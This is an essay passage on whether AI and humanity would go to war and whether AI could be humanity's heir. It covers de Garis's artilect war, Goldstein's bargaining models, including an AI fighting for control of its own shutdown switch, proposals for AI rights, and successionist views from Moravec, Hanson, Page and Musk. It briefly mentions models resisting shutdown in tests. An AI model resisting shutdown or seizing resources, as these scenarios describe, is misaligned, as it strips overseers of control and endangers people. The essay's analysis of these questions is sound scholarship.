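In de Garis's forecast, the path to war begins when molecule-sized robots let scientists study and simulate a whole human brain. Companies would use what the scientists learned to make household robots and similar products, and the industry would become the largest in the world. As the products grew smarter every year, ordinary people would start asking whether the machines would overtake them. Political parties would form around the three camps. Alarm would then turn to panic, and opponents would assassinate the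 heads of AI companies and burn down robot factories.

In de Garis's forecast, the Terrans resort to mass killing because they could defeat other humans but not an artilect, so they have to act before one exists. He expected them to seize control of a world government, which he thought would probably exist by mid-century, and begin exterminating Cosmists and Cyborgs. They would justify killing a few million people as necessary to save billions. But the Cosmists would have foreseen the attack and armed themselves, so the purge would become a war. Given the weapons of the late twenty-first century, de Garis predicted "gigadeath", or billions of deaths.

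De Garis gets that number by extending a graph of war deaths. The Napoleonic Wars killed about 1 million people, the First World War 20 million and the Second World War 50 to 100 million, so a line through them reaches billions by the end of this century. Nuclear weapons make billions of deaths possible, but three wars chosen for their size cannot support a prediction that they will happen. No war in the eight decades since 1945 has been deadlier than the Second World War.

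The purge is the weakest step in de Garis's forecast. Terrans need to stop people building artilects, and a law that closed the laboratories would do that without killing anyone. Such a law would be hard to achieve. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, note that governments would first have to agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, and each would still want the benefits of advanced AI for itself. The ban would also have to last for thousands of years. But governments could monitor the special chips that the largest models need, which are scarce and very difficult to make.

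The two sides might also coexist. Finney's *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997) describes an earlier version of de Garis's forecast in which the Cosmists escape into space and leave Earth to the Terrans. The roboticist Hans Moravec had suggested that such a separation would bring stability, though only for a time.

### How evenly would humanity divide?

De Garis used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination. Usually neither side got more than 60 percent, and he thought such an even split would make the war more bitter. But people who attend talks on artilects are not a representative sample of humanity. The Blue Rose survey, in which most Americans wanted humans to stay in charge, suggests that the Terrans would be a large majority.

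In October 2026 Torres argued that a lopsided division could be dangerous too. Torres says a tiny community with disproportionate power is pursuing rule by AI against almost everyone else's wishes, without having thought hard about how the transition would go. Torres strongly doubts that the public will change its mind once it understands the paradise on offer, as members of that community might argue. If the public remains opposed and the builders do not stop, Torres suggests, the pursuit of superintelligence could itself provoke war. Torres presents this as a hypothesis and advocates no response beyond debate and persuasion.

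A large majority can usually get its way through elections and regulation, so its size alone is no reason to expect violence. Violence is more likely if the builders are beyond their opponents' reach, such as in another country. De Garis expected the American and Chinese defence ministries to be committed Cosmists, since neither could let the other get ahead. A government that feared a rival's project might attack it, much as Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. *The Singleton Paradox*, an article in a military journal, describes a possible war between those who already have an AI that makes their central decisions and those still trying to build one. Draper (2020), in *Optimising Peace Through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, worried that a nation might use a superintelligence to fight for world domination, and proposed a treaty among all nations to make war less normal.

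These are all wars that humans might start over AI. Whether humans and AI would fight each other is a separate question, and de Garis mostly assumed the answer.

### Why conflicting interests do not usually lead to war

Two sides can badly want the same thing and still not fight over it, because of the losses that fighting brings. According to an interview from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, scholars now think that a dispute only partly explains a war, and that one also has to ask why the two sides failed to strike a bargain. They used to explain the Second World War by Hitler's desire for territory.

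The philosopher Simon Goldstein applied this theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), building on work by the political scientist James Fearon. Goldstein considers AI systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours, and the ability to anticipate what humans will do. They do not need their own government, because they could fight a civil war inside a human state.

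Suppose humans and an AI both want a prize worth 100, such as the world's supply of computer chips. The AI would win a war with probability 0.6. Whoever won, the AI would lose 10 from the fighting and humans would lose 15. On average, war is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the AI and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to humans. Any peaceful split that gives the AI more than 50 but less than 75 is better for both than fighting. The range is 25 wide because peace saves the 25 that war would destroy.

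They might still fight if they disagreed about who would win. If humans thought the AI's chance was only 0.3, they would expect 0.7 × 100 − 15 = 55 from a war. The AI would still insist on 50, so the two demands would add up to 105, more than the 100 at stake. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI. An AI's test scores don't show how likely it is to win a war, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. Many people may also assume that an AI will always be a docile tool, and so consider a human victory almost certain.

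### The commitment problem

Even if both sides know the odds exactly, peace can fail when the odds are about to change, for example if the AI's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 while everything else stays the same.

| AI's chance of winning | Value of war to the AI | Value of war to humans | AI's share in a peaceful split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 25 | 50 to 75 |
| 0.9 | 80 | −5 | 80 to 100 |

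Fighting now, with a 40 per cent chance of winning, is worth 25 to humans. Once the AI is stronger, it will accept no less than 80, which leaves humans with at most 20. If humans foresee this change, they do better to attack now. The AI may foresee that and attack first.

Both sides would prefer a deal that permanently gave the AI 70 and humans 30, since fighting now is worth only 50 to the AI and 25 to humans. But the AI cannot credibly promise to stop at 70. Once its chance of winning reaches 0.9, fighting would be worth 80 to it, and no court or police force could hold it to the agreement. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a bargain to war but one side will later have a reason to break it.

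De Garis's Terrans reason the same way. They strike first because the Cosmists are about to acquire an ally that nobody could defeat, and no promise about that ally's behavior would reassure the Terrans. Some historians have explained real wars this way too, arguing, for example, that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect the AI's chance of winning a war to increase. Models improve predictably as developers spend more on data and computing power, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they can help build better models. Sudden gains are the most dangerous because they leave no time to adjust a bargain, which may be possible when the change is gradual.

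### What the example leaves out

The example compares a war now with a settlement later, but leaves out what humans could receive in the meantime. Suppose instead that the prize yields 100 every year, the AI becomes stronger after the first year, and whoever wins a war keeps everything from then on. If there are only two years, fighting at once is worth 0.4 × 200 − 15 = 65 to humans. The AI could keep the peace by letting humans have 70 in the first year and 20 in the second. Humans would then get 90 in total, and the AI would still get the 110 it would expect from fighting at once.

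Early concessions from the AI can't prevent a war when the future is long. With three years after the change, fighting at once is worth 145 to humans, while peace is worth at most 140, even if the AI gives them the whole of the first year's prize. If the prize is control of the world for all the centuries to come, nothing the AI could hand over in the first few years would be enough.

Attitudes to risk could favour peace. The 25 that humans expect from war is an average over a 40 per cent chance of winning everything and a 60 per cent chance of losing, which might mean extinction. Many people would prefer a guaranteed 20 to that gamble, but the 20 is not guaranteed, because the AI's chance of winning could keep rising. An AI certain to win without losses would have no reason to leave humans anything unless it cared about them.

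At that point the model no longer applies, as Goldstein acknowledges by comparing the situation to humans stepping on anthills. A commenter on *Will AI and Humanity Go to War*, Goldstein's introduction to the paper on the forum LessWrong, goes further and compares AI doom to a natural disaster: "You can't negotiate with a hurricane." The comparison is less apt before that point, because an AI with goals, unlike a hurricane, might respond to offers. But the period in which bargaining matters may be short if AI passes through the human range of power quickly.

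The example also assumes that the AI would fight for its share whenever fighting would benefit it. The shutdown tests give this only limited support, since most of the models that resisted stopped when given clearer instructions.

### Goods that cannot be divided

The two sides can agree on a split between 50 and 75 only if they can divide the prize. Suppose the prize is the final say over whether humans may switch the AI off. Only one side can have it, so the AI gets either 0 or 100. Both numbers are outside the range, so the side that would get nothing prefers to fight.

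Humans might get around this by keeping the switch and giving the AI something else it values, such as computing time, as long as it was worth between 50 and 75. The two sides could also draw lots. A draw that gave the AI a 60 per cent chance of winning would be worth 60 to the AI and 40 to humans, which is better than war for both. But the loser would then have a reason to fight, so this solution again depends on a promise. And if human survival is at stake, no compensation can make up for losing, because no humans would be left to receive it.

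Some goods can be divided but are dangerous to divide. For example, a switch might work on only some copies of the AI, or the AI might be allowed to improve itself only up to a point. Goldstein notes that any such concession also changes who would win a later war. A side that gives up a little of such a good has less to bargain with next time. Fearon gives the example of the Golan Heights in 1967, where holding the high ground would give either side a military advantage.

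If a war began, humans and AI might find it hard to limit it. Human armies sometimes spare the other side's civilians and cities in the hope that it will spare theirs. An AI may have no civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities, so the two sides might be unable to offer each other similar restraint.

### Whether legal rights for AI would keep the peace

Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI improves, measuring its abilities better, and perhaps giving AI systems citizenship or a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. A limit would deal with the commitment problem directly, since the AI's chance in the example would stay at 0.6, but it would face the same difficulties as a ban. A territory would give the two sides a border to respect, but humans would have to give up some of the control they might be fighting to keep.

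Goldstein developed a different remedy with the law professor Peter Salib. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models humans and AI as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, and each gets a third of what it would have got if neither had attacked.

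Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI a right not to be shut down would be an unreliable fix, because whatever the right gives to the AI it takes from humans. To keep the AI obedient, humans would have to leave it more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting back. They would also have to keep more than 3,000 themselves. Otherwise they would do better to stop exploiting the AI, and it would then attack. Both conditions can hold when there is 5,000 to share, but not if an unopposed attack yields only 3,999. The AI might also reasonably expect humans to withdraw a right that took so much from them.

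Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking. The value of future trade gives each side a reason not to destroy the other.

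This assumes that both sides are very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But it could be a bigger problem. If a side valued each trade 0.1 per cent less than the one before, its total would never exceed 3,000, however many trades it made. The figures are only illustrative, and larger trades would make peace easier to sustain. But each side would still have to expect the other to trade, because a side that expects an attack does best by attacking too.

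Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AI became better at every job. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour will still pay an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost work. Similarly, an AI short of computing power might hire people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. But an AI short of energy would do better to take the electricity that humans need to stay alive. So the scheme works best where premise 3 of the conflict argument, that humans and AI may need the same resources, is false.

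In the earlier example, trade would help. If it raised the value of peace from 100 to 130, an AI with a 0.9 chance of winning could take its 80 and leave humans 50, twice what they would get by fighting now. But the AI could offer much less, because war would by then be worth −5 to humans, and they would do better to accept a much smaller share than to fight.

The main objection to AI rights is that they could speed up the displacement of humans they are meant to prevent. An AI that can earn money and own property can buy more computing power, political influence or weapons, and might grow strong enough to stop needing humans. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights could not make war more likely in their model, because war is practically certain without rights. They accept that a delayed war could be worse, and would forbid AI systems from buying weapons or improving themselves without human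 oversight. They would also deny AI systems the rights to privacy and to reproduce.

That reply depends on the assumption that war is otherwise nearly certain. If humans and AI would probably have avoided war anyway, rights that made the AI richer could add more danger than they removed. The rules would also need enforcing against an AI that might be growing stronger than the enforcers.

AI systems could displace humans without a war. If they worked faster than people and saved most of what they earned, they could buy up land, companies and power stations from willing sellers. Humans might eventually own so little that they no longer decided anything important.

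## Hans Moravec's "mind children" and the claim that AI would be our descendant

If AI systems came to own nearly everything, some people would describe this as humanity leaving its estate to its children. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known case for that view in *Mind Children* (1988), where he looked forward to a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

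### Culture as a second inheritance

Moravec's argument starts from the fact that people pass on both genes, which carry instructions for building a body, and culture, which includes languages, tools, laws and songs and is stored in brains, libraries and now computers. Our distant ancestors inherited almost everything through genes, but Moravec thought that humans had come to rely on culture as well, and that culture was growing much faster. Culture still needs people to keep it going, but machines do more of that work every year, and he expected them eventually to repair, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Our DNA would then "find itself out of a job", because culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next.

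Moravec called this a "genetic takeover", a term he took from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that life began as clay crystals. According to Cairns-Smith, some crystals produced organic molecules that helped them grow. The molecules later became able to copy themselves, and life carried on without the clay. In Moravec's version, humans are in the position of the clay. The comparison is not very comforting, because the clay left no clay descendants, only a process it had started.

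The first step of the argument has recent support. Nautilus describes work by Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine, who argue that culture has overtaken genetics as the main force in human evolution because cultural practices spread faster than genes can. But their work concerns culture among living people, and does not show that culture would keep its value without people. Nor does changing faster make one inheritance more important than another, since people need their kidneys more than they need clothing fashions, which change much faster.

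In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reached a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of the human brain. He cited experiments in which people could not learn and retain more than about two bits of information a second for long. Someone who kept that up for twelve hours a day over a century would store about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky expected people to overcome such limits by replacing their brains with better artificial parts until they became machines. He therefore saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace us, as if "us" and "them" were two groups. He wrote that robots would inherit the earth, "but they will be our children", and that our job was to make sure the long struggle of evolution was not wasted.

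Minsky uses "mind-children" both for people who have replaced their brains with machinery and for robots designed from scratch, and he moves too quickly from one to the other. A woman who replaced her brain a little at a time over thirty years might well still be the same woman, but that gives her no reason to see herself in a robot that a company designed.

### Robin Hanson's Darwinian version

The economist Robin Hanson argued in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that future AIs are "literally our descendants", and that fighting them because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". He holds that evolution has made creatures wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones, and he places AIs in the second group. To support this, he defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of that person code for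 their own behaviour and their descendants' behaviour. By that definition, most human genes have been cultural for at least ten thousand years, and AIs that learn from us to value love, music and democracy will pass those genes on.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson accepts the odd result that a novel is a descendant of its author. If someone kicks a pebble and it sets other pebbles rolling, those are technically descendants too, though poor ones, because they share few features with the person and soon stop. AIs would be much better descendants, he argues, because they are inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they can, and their line could continue indefinitely.

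Tim Tyler, who writes about cultural evolution, replied in *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) that the answer depends on which line of inheritance is meant. A person carries DNA, ideas and gut bacteria, and each has its own descendants. AIs would continue the line of our ideas but end the line of our DNA. On Tyler's account, people who object to this are making no evolutionary mistake, since they are objecting on behalf of one lineage to competition from another. Hamilton's rule supports the same conclusion, since a machine shares none of our genes.

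Even if Hanson were right about what natural selection favours, people would have no duty to want it. Couples who use contraception act against what natural selection favours, and few of us think they are making an error. One reader of Hanson's post objected that people care about human descendants because of their instincts and traditions, and that stretching the word "descendant" to cover AIs does not transfer this care to them.

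Hanson also compares AIs to future settlers in space. Someone might want to ban space travel because the settlers could one day outnumber the people on Earth and attack them. He argues that before anyone has left, the settlers and the people who stay are both only possible descendants of ours, and we have no general evolutionary reason to prefer one group to the other. He allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. In the case of AI, that exception seems to cover almost everyone, because most parents' grandchildren will be human and less suited than AIs to a world that AIs run.

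Hanson has a better argument, which *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* reconstructs in two parts: AIs will resemble us more than people worried about AI suppose, and future humans will resemble us less. If both are true, fearing AIs more than future humans may be mere favouritism towards our own group. A farmer from ten thousand years ago might well be appalled by much of what we believe, and our distant descendants could appal us. But those descendants would probably still get hungry, fall in love and grieve for their dead, while an AI's values might fall outside the range that human nature allows.

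In answers published by Econlib (2016), Hanson rated possible futures on a scale from 0 to 10. He gave a 2 to humans continuing without any AI until they died out naturally. He gave a 5 to reaching an age of emulations, which are software copies of human brains, and a 4.9 to the same future if biological humans went extinct a year later. The economist Bryan Caplan, who had asked the questions, was dismayed that Hanson treated the extinction of biological humans as such a minor loss. But an emulation begins as a copy of a particular person, so someone could accept Hanson's 4.9 and still give a far lower score to a future of machines that were not copied from people.

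### What makes something a descendant?

Most children pass every test of descent to some degree, so we rarely have to choose between the tests. Children come from their parents' bodies, grow up in their care, hear the family stories and pick up at least some of the family's values. A machine can pass some tests and fail others. The table applies five tests to an uploaded human mind, a model trained on human text, and an AI whose goals are alien to us.

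| Test | Uploaded mind | Model trained on human text | AI with alien goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological descent | No, but it copies someone who was born | No | No |
| Causal origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared values | Yes, at first | Partly, and this is hard to check | No |
| Memory | It remembers a human life | It knows about many lives but has lived none of them | It may know our history as information |
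| Upbringing | It had a human childhood | Its developers correct its behaviour | Perhaps, but without success |

Biological descent is too strict a test of whether an AI would be our descendant, since adopted children are full members of their families, but counting anything we create would be too loose. A reply to the *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* points out that one could also call a computer virus our child, and that this would not tell us how to treat it.

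Shared values matter a great deal when we ask whom we would like to succeed us, but they do not make anyone a descendant. A son who rejects everything his parents believe is still their son, and a stranger does not become their child by agreeing with them about everything. Shared memory does not make someone a descendant either, since a burglar who reads all of a family's letters learns its history without becoming part of the family.

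The most interesting argument for calling a model trained on human text our descendant is its upbringing. Moravec wrote that the machines of the 1980s needed the "parental care and hovering attention of any newborn", and today's developers spend months correcting their models. But a parent and child also get to know and change each other. Developers mostly train a model by adjusting its weights until its answers score well, and they may still not know what it will do in a new situation.

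In the 2012 comment, Hanson warned against taking the correction too far. We teach values to children, he wrote, but we are often revolted by "extreme brainwashing scenarios" that leave them unable to question what they have learned. He called the attempt to fix our successors' values "value totalitarianism", though he accepted it as one possible response to conflict between generations. The comparison would be stronger if an AI, like a child, had a nature of its own that training suppressed. But an AI gets whatever goals it has from how people build and train it, so developers who refuse to choose its values leave them to chance without making the AI any freer.

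The uploaded mind therefore has a strong claim to be a descendant, and may even be the original person, while the model trained on human text has a weaker claim. The only test the AI with alien goals clearly passes is causal origin, which Hanson's pebbles pass too. These last two could be the same system, because a model can learn a lot about human values without adopting them. Knowing our culture would then make it better at getting what it wants from us. Hanson's view gives little support to such a machine, since the descendants he thinks most worth indulging include those "who least hurt other descendants".

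### Whether humanity could outlive *Homo sapiens*

Some philosophers define humanity broadly enough to include its successors. Nick Bostrom defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would arguably include the paperclip maximizer. Under that definition, humanity would survive the maximizer's takeover, but Bostrom would still regard the takeover as a disaster. Greaves and Tarsney write in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that existential catastrophe is often defined to include both the extinction of such life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development.

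In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) count successors as human only if they are our descendants and have moral status comparable to ours. This excludes a paperclip maximizer that feels nothing, if moral status requires feeling. But an AI with alien goals might be conscious and have moral status. Whether it counted as human would then depend on whether being built by us is enough to make it our descendant.

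Torres objects that both definitions let *Homo sapiens* vanish without human extinction, so two people who say we should avoid human extinction may agree only in their words. One may want our species to continue while the other is working to create the species that supplants it. This seems right, and a donor who gives money to prevent human extinction may be surprised to learn that the recipients would accept a future without people. Both people would still want to stop a pandemic from killing everyone next year, because no worthy successor exists yet, but they would disagree once one existed.

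In *'Humanity'*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity requires human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. To show that bodies aren't enough, she considers a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. Members of *Homo sapiens* would live on, but without complex language, art or science, and many of us would say that humanity was over. Machines could have the abilities we would lose, but if uploads or AIs replaced us, she thinks humanity would be extinct even if they could do everything we do. Her reason comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos who writes the symphonies, but it can matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

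This is probably closer to what most people mean by humanity, although kinship does not depend entirely on having a human body. If a man's dying mother uploaded her mind, and the upload still remembered his childhood and worried about his health, he might feel closer to it than to most living humans. But if machines killed everyone alive today, calling the machines human would not make those deaths acceptable.

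### Transforming people and replacing them

Torres's distinction between transforming humans and replacing them is more useful. *No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989), a review of *Mind Children*, quotes Moravec's description of how a person might become a machine. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake and writes a program that imitates one thin layer of the brain. The patient can press a button to switch between the layer and the program. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. By the end, the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. The patient has been transformed if they survive this process, but if the result is only a copy, they have died and been replaced by a very close descendant.

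Moravec looked forward both to people transforming themselves and to people building new AIs that had never been human. "We can change ourselves," he told *Wired* in an interview archived by Elon University, "and we can also build new children". In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) treated the difference as partly one of perspective. Depending on your point of view, humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new.

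But which of these had happened would be a matter of fact, settled by counting how many of the people alive at the start had become machines. If a thousand rich people uploaded their minds and everyone else died out, humanity would have turned a thousand people into machines and lost billions. Wanting to be among the thousand does not make someone a successionist. Torres notes that Sam Altman, who does not appear to be a successionist, has signed up with a company to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon.

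Moravec's 1994 forecast also suggests that the distinction could fade. He imagined taxes on robot companies funding a "long, comfortable retirement" for biological humans, with the retirement age gradually falling towards birth. Only humans would ever have the vote. Moravec thought this would trouble few people, because engineers could build robots that enjoyed serving. Anyone who wanted to become a powerful machine would have to give up their legal status as a human and leave Earth, and would receive a payment to set up a home in space.

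In space, Moravec predicted, former humans would meet former companies, the space divisions of robot firms that had failed on Earth. Both would keep redesigning themselves and exchanging designs until their different origins became hard to see. The laws built into the companies would lose importance, since no human voters would be there to maintain them. An entity that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten for its materials and useful thoughts, and Moravec suggested that this might be the routine fate of humans who left Earth too late. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in *Robot* (Moravec, 1999) that machines are "children of our minds" partly because they share our goals and values. He expected former humans to remain "humanly decent", but in his forecast competition would ultimately determine which characters survive.

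### Would artificial heirs give our lives meaning?

Another reason to care about successors does not depend on descent. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what we value now depends on people living after us. He asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan, but that thirty days after your death an asteroid or other catastrophe will destroy all human life. In a second case, nobody dies early, but all humans have become infertile, so the people alive today are the last. Scheffler thought that either discovery would drive many of us to despair and make much of what we do seem pointless. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little reason to go on if nobody would be around to need a cure. The infertility case is more revealing because no one in it loses a friend or a child to a disaster, so the grief would be for strangers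 who will never be born.

John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, accepts all this and asks whether the strangers have to be human. We have no family tie to most of the people we would mourn in the infertility case, so genetic parenthood cannot be what matters. Danaher concludes that we need future beings who live roughly as we do, with similar values and projects. Robots like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, could meet that condition, and he thinks they might do it better than our biological descendants. They could survive long journeys between stars without air or water, they need not suffer from our diseases, and no woman would have to go through pregnancy to create them.

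To support this, Danaher repeats the doomsday case with a next generation consisting only of Data-like robots, which a meteor or a computer virus will destroy thirty days after your death. He expects us to feel the same despair as before. But in this example the robots are the only heirs we have. Shipwrecked sailors would despair if their leaky lifeboat sank, but that would not show that the lifeboat was as good as the ship. A fairer test would be to imagine that everyone is infertile and that we then learn robots will carry on. The news might console a physicist whose theory the robots could finish, but it would probably do less for a midwife, whose work depends on people having children.

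Danaher also infers too quickly from the claim that family ties don't matter that similar lives are enough. The unborn strangers in Scheffler's example are all human, so we can't use it to determine whether we mourn them because they are human or because they would have lived like us.

The robots might also have no conscious experience. Danaher replies that we can never be certain that other people are conscious either, and that we judge by their behaviour. But we also know that other people have brains like ours and came about in the same way. The behaviour of a machine trained to imitate us is much weaker evidence of consciousness, as with the models trained to plead for their survival.

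Such robust beings might also be unable to care about what we care about. Scheffler himself thinks that many human values make sense only for creatures who can be hurt and die. Leithauser had made a similar point about art, arguing that readers can follow *Hamlet* after four centuries partly because they too are helpless in the face of death. Danaher answers that robots would still face accidents, violence and loss of power, and that their abilities should be at most slightly beyond the human range. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case for preferring robots, because they have fewer advantages the more they resemble us. If they share fewer of our weaknesses, we can be less sure that they would value what we leave them.

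Danaher argues that artificial offspring are more likely than biological ones to give us lasting heirs, and that we can pursue both paths at once. The biggest gap in this argument is that pursuing the second path could lower our chance of having such heirs, because failure on it could destroy the first. Suppose, using invented figures, that humans alone have a 50 per cent chance of lasting long enough to satisfy Scheffler. AIs that share our values have a 90 per cent chance, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that the AIs we build will share them. If AIs with other values leave us alone, building AI raises our chance of having suitable heirs from 50 per cent to 72.5 per cent. If they wipe us out, building AI lowers it to 47.5 per cent.

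Danaher acknowledges the danger and asks only for care. He claims that we have a reason to create artificial offspring, though other considerations might outweigh it, and he does not propose to end human reproduction. So even if his argument succeeds, it supports giving humanity additional heirs rather than replacing the ones we would otherwise have.

### The comparison with parents

Moravec held that because intelligent machines are our children, we will want them to surpass us. Richard Sutton also compares AIs to children. Good parents often hope that their children will surpass them, but they do not normally expect their children to displace everyone else's, and they would be horrified if a child killed rivals to become the best at something.

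For most people, an AI would be somebody else's child. A few companies build the most capable systems, and the millions of people who wrote the text those systems learn from are parents only in a very weak sense. Hardly any of them agreed to it. Biological descent spreads much more widely. Because families intermarry, a woman who has children today could easily be an ancestor of everyone alive several thousand years from now. If AIs replaced those future people, her line would end, even if the AIs had learned from things she wrote.

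The timing is also different. Parents grow old and die whatever their children do, so children take over places their parents would have left anyway. An AI that took over in the next few decades would displace people in the middle of their lives and children who had not yet grown up. Even within families, inheritance has a similar limit, since many legal systems bar people from inheriting from a relative they murdered.

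The comparison does support some generosity toward AIs. Parents accept that their children will develop in ways they did not choose, and they don't demand obedience forever. If some AIs turn out to be conscious, we may owe them something similar, such as decent treatment and some freedom to pursue their own aims. That would give them a share of the future while humans kept theirs, much as a new child shares the family's attention with the other children.

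## Larry Page, Elon Musk and the charge of speciesism

Premise 4 of the conflict argument is that developers who see AI as humanity's successor may not side with humans. The best-known evidence for it is a conversation at Elon Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley, California. Musk feared that machines would destroy humanity, and Larry Page, then the head of Google, called him a speciesist for putting humans ahead of digital minds.

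### What Page and Musk said to each other

The physicist Max Tegmark, who was one of the guests, describes in *Life 3.0* (2017) a debate on the night of 18 July 2015 that ran into the early hours as more and more people gathered to listen. Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He thought life should spread through the galaxy, and that it would have to be digital to do so. He also argued that if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them, things would almost certainly turn out well. Musk kept asking how Page could be so confident that digital life would not destroy everything we care about. At times Page called him a "specieist", which Tegmark explains as treating some life forms as inferior just because they are based on silicon rather than carbon.

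Over dinner that evening, Page had told Tegmark that whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. But consciousness seems relevant to the charge of speciesism, because Musk would hardly wrong machines that felt nothing by preferring humans.

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with two people who were at the party, also places the argument in July 2015. It reports that Page expected humans eventually to merge with machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best one won. Musk answered that in that case humanity was doomed. Page's prediction is hard to reconcile with his confidence that all would be well, since some kinds of intelligence would lose the competition.

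Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the argument to a birthday party in 2013. In the extract TIME published, Page asks why it would matter if machines one day surpassed humans in intelligence and even consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. In *The control key* (2023), which prints more of the passage, Musk replies that human consciousness is a precious flicker of light in the universe and that we should not let it go out, a view Page found sentimental.

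The *Complaint* against OpenAI (Musk, 2024) also gives the year as 2013, but this adds little support because the warning it puts in quotation marks matches Isaacson's own sentence almost word for word. It also dates Musk's retort, "Well, yes, I am pro-human", to 2013, while a news report that Astral Codex Ten quotes places it at the 2015 party. So there may have been only one argument, which Isaacson put in the wrong year. But Musk and Page often talked about AI and could easily have had the same quarrel twice.

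The quarrel's date affects what it can explain. If it happened in 2013, it came just before Google bought the AI company DeepMind and would help explain why Musk tried to buy DeepMind first. If it happened in 2015, it came a few months before Musk and others founded OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk gave the 2015 date when he testified against OpenAI in April 2026. He told the jury that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a speciesist.

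Musk's testimony also contained the harshest version of what Page said. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied "that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk was under oath, but he was recalling a conversation from about a decade earlier, and the story helped his case. Neither Tegmark nor Metz and colleagues report the remark. Musk may well believe his version. Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* notes that he spoke in a monotone and became most animated when he recounted his talks with Page. The jury did not have to decide what Page had said at a party. It sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

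Page does not appear to have given his own account in public. In a 2014 TED interview with Charlie Rose, he called Musk's aim to "back up humanity" by settling Mars a worthy goal, which suggests he did not want humanity gone soon. The claim that Page hoped for a "digital god" comes from Musk, as quoted in Fortune (2023). Together, the accounts support the conclusion that Page wanted digital minds to inherit the galaxy and thought Musk's fears were exaggerated, but they are much weaker evidence that he would have accepted everyone's death.

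### The biological bootloader

A bootloader is a small program that loads the operating system when a computer starts and then has nothing left to do. In August 2014 Musk wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this role was increasingly probable. Arena's *The Silicon Man* sets this beside an April 2025 post in which he repeated the comparison without expressing that hope. On 5 October 2026 he went further and wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

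Many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement, and Torres collects several of their responses. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and wrote that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally revealed what he really believed. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, understood Musk to mean that humanity is building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder reading, in which Musk recast his old warning as a description of what success might look like but kept his concerns about safety.

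The post's wording allows either reading. Musk may have meant that if humans are only a bootloader, this is the best result they can hope for, just as a woman in a hospice can call a peaceful death a great outcome for someone in her condition without asking to die. But he didn't write "if", and he didn't mention humans also travelling to the stars. The replacement reading is therefore natural, though one sentence on social media isn't enough to establish it.

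On either reading, Musk had moved close to what Page said in 2015 about life spreading through the galaxy in digital form. He may not have had to change his values much to do so. In Isaacson's account, he defended humanity as the bearer of consciousness, and that defence gives no special reason to keep humans if machines can be conscious too. Ball wrote that Musk had also recently suggested that AI models are moral patients.

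### Peter Singer's argument

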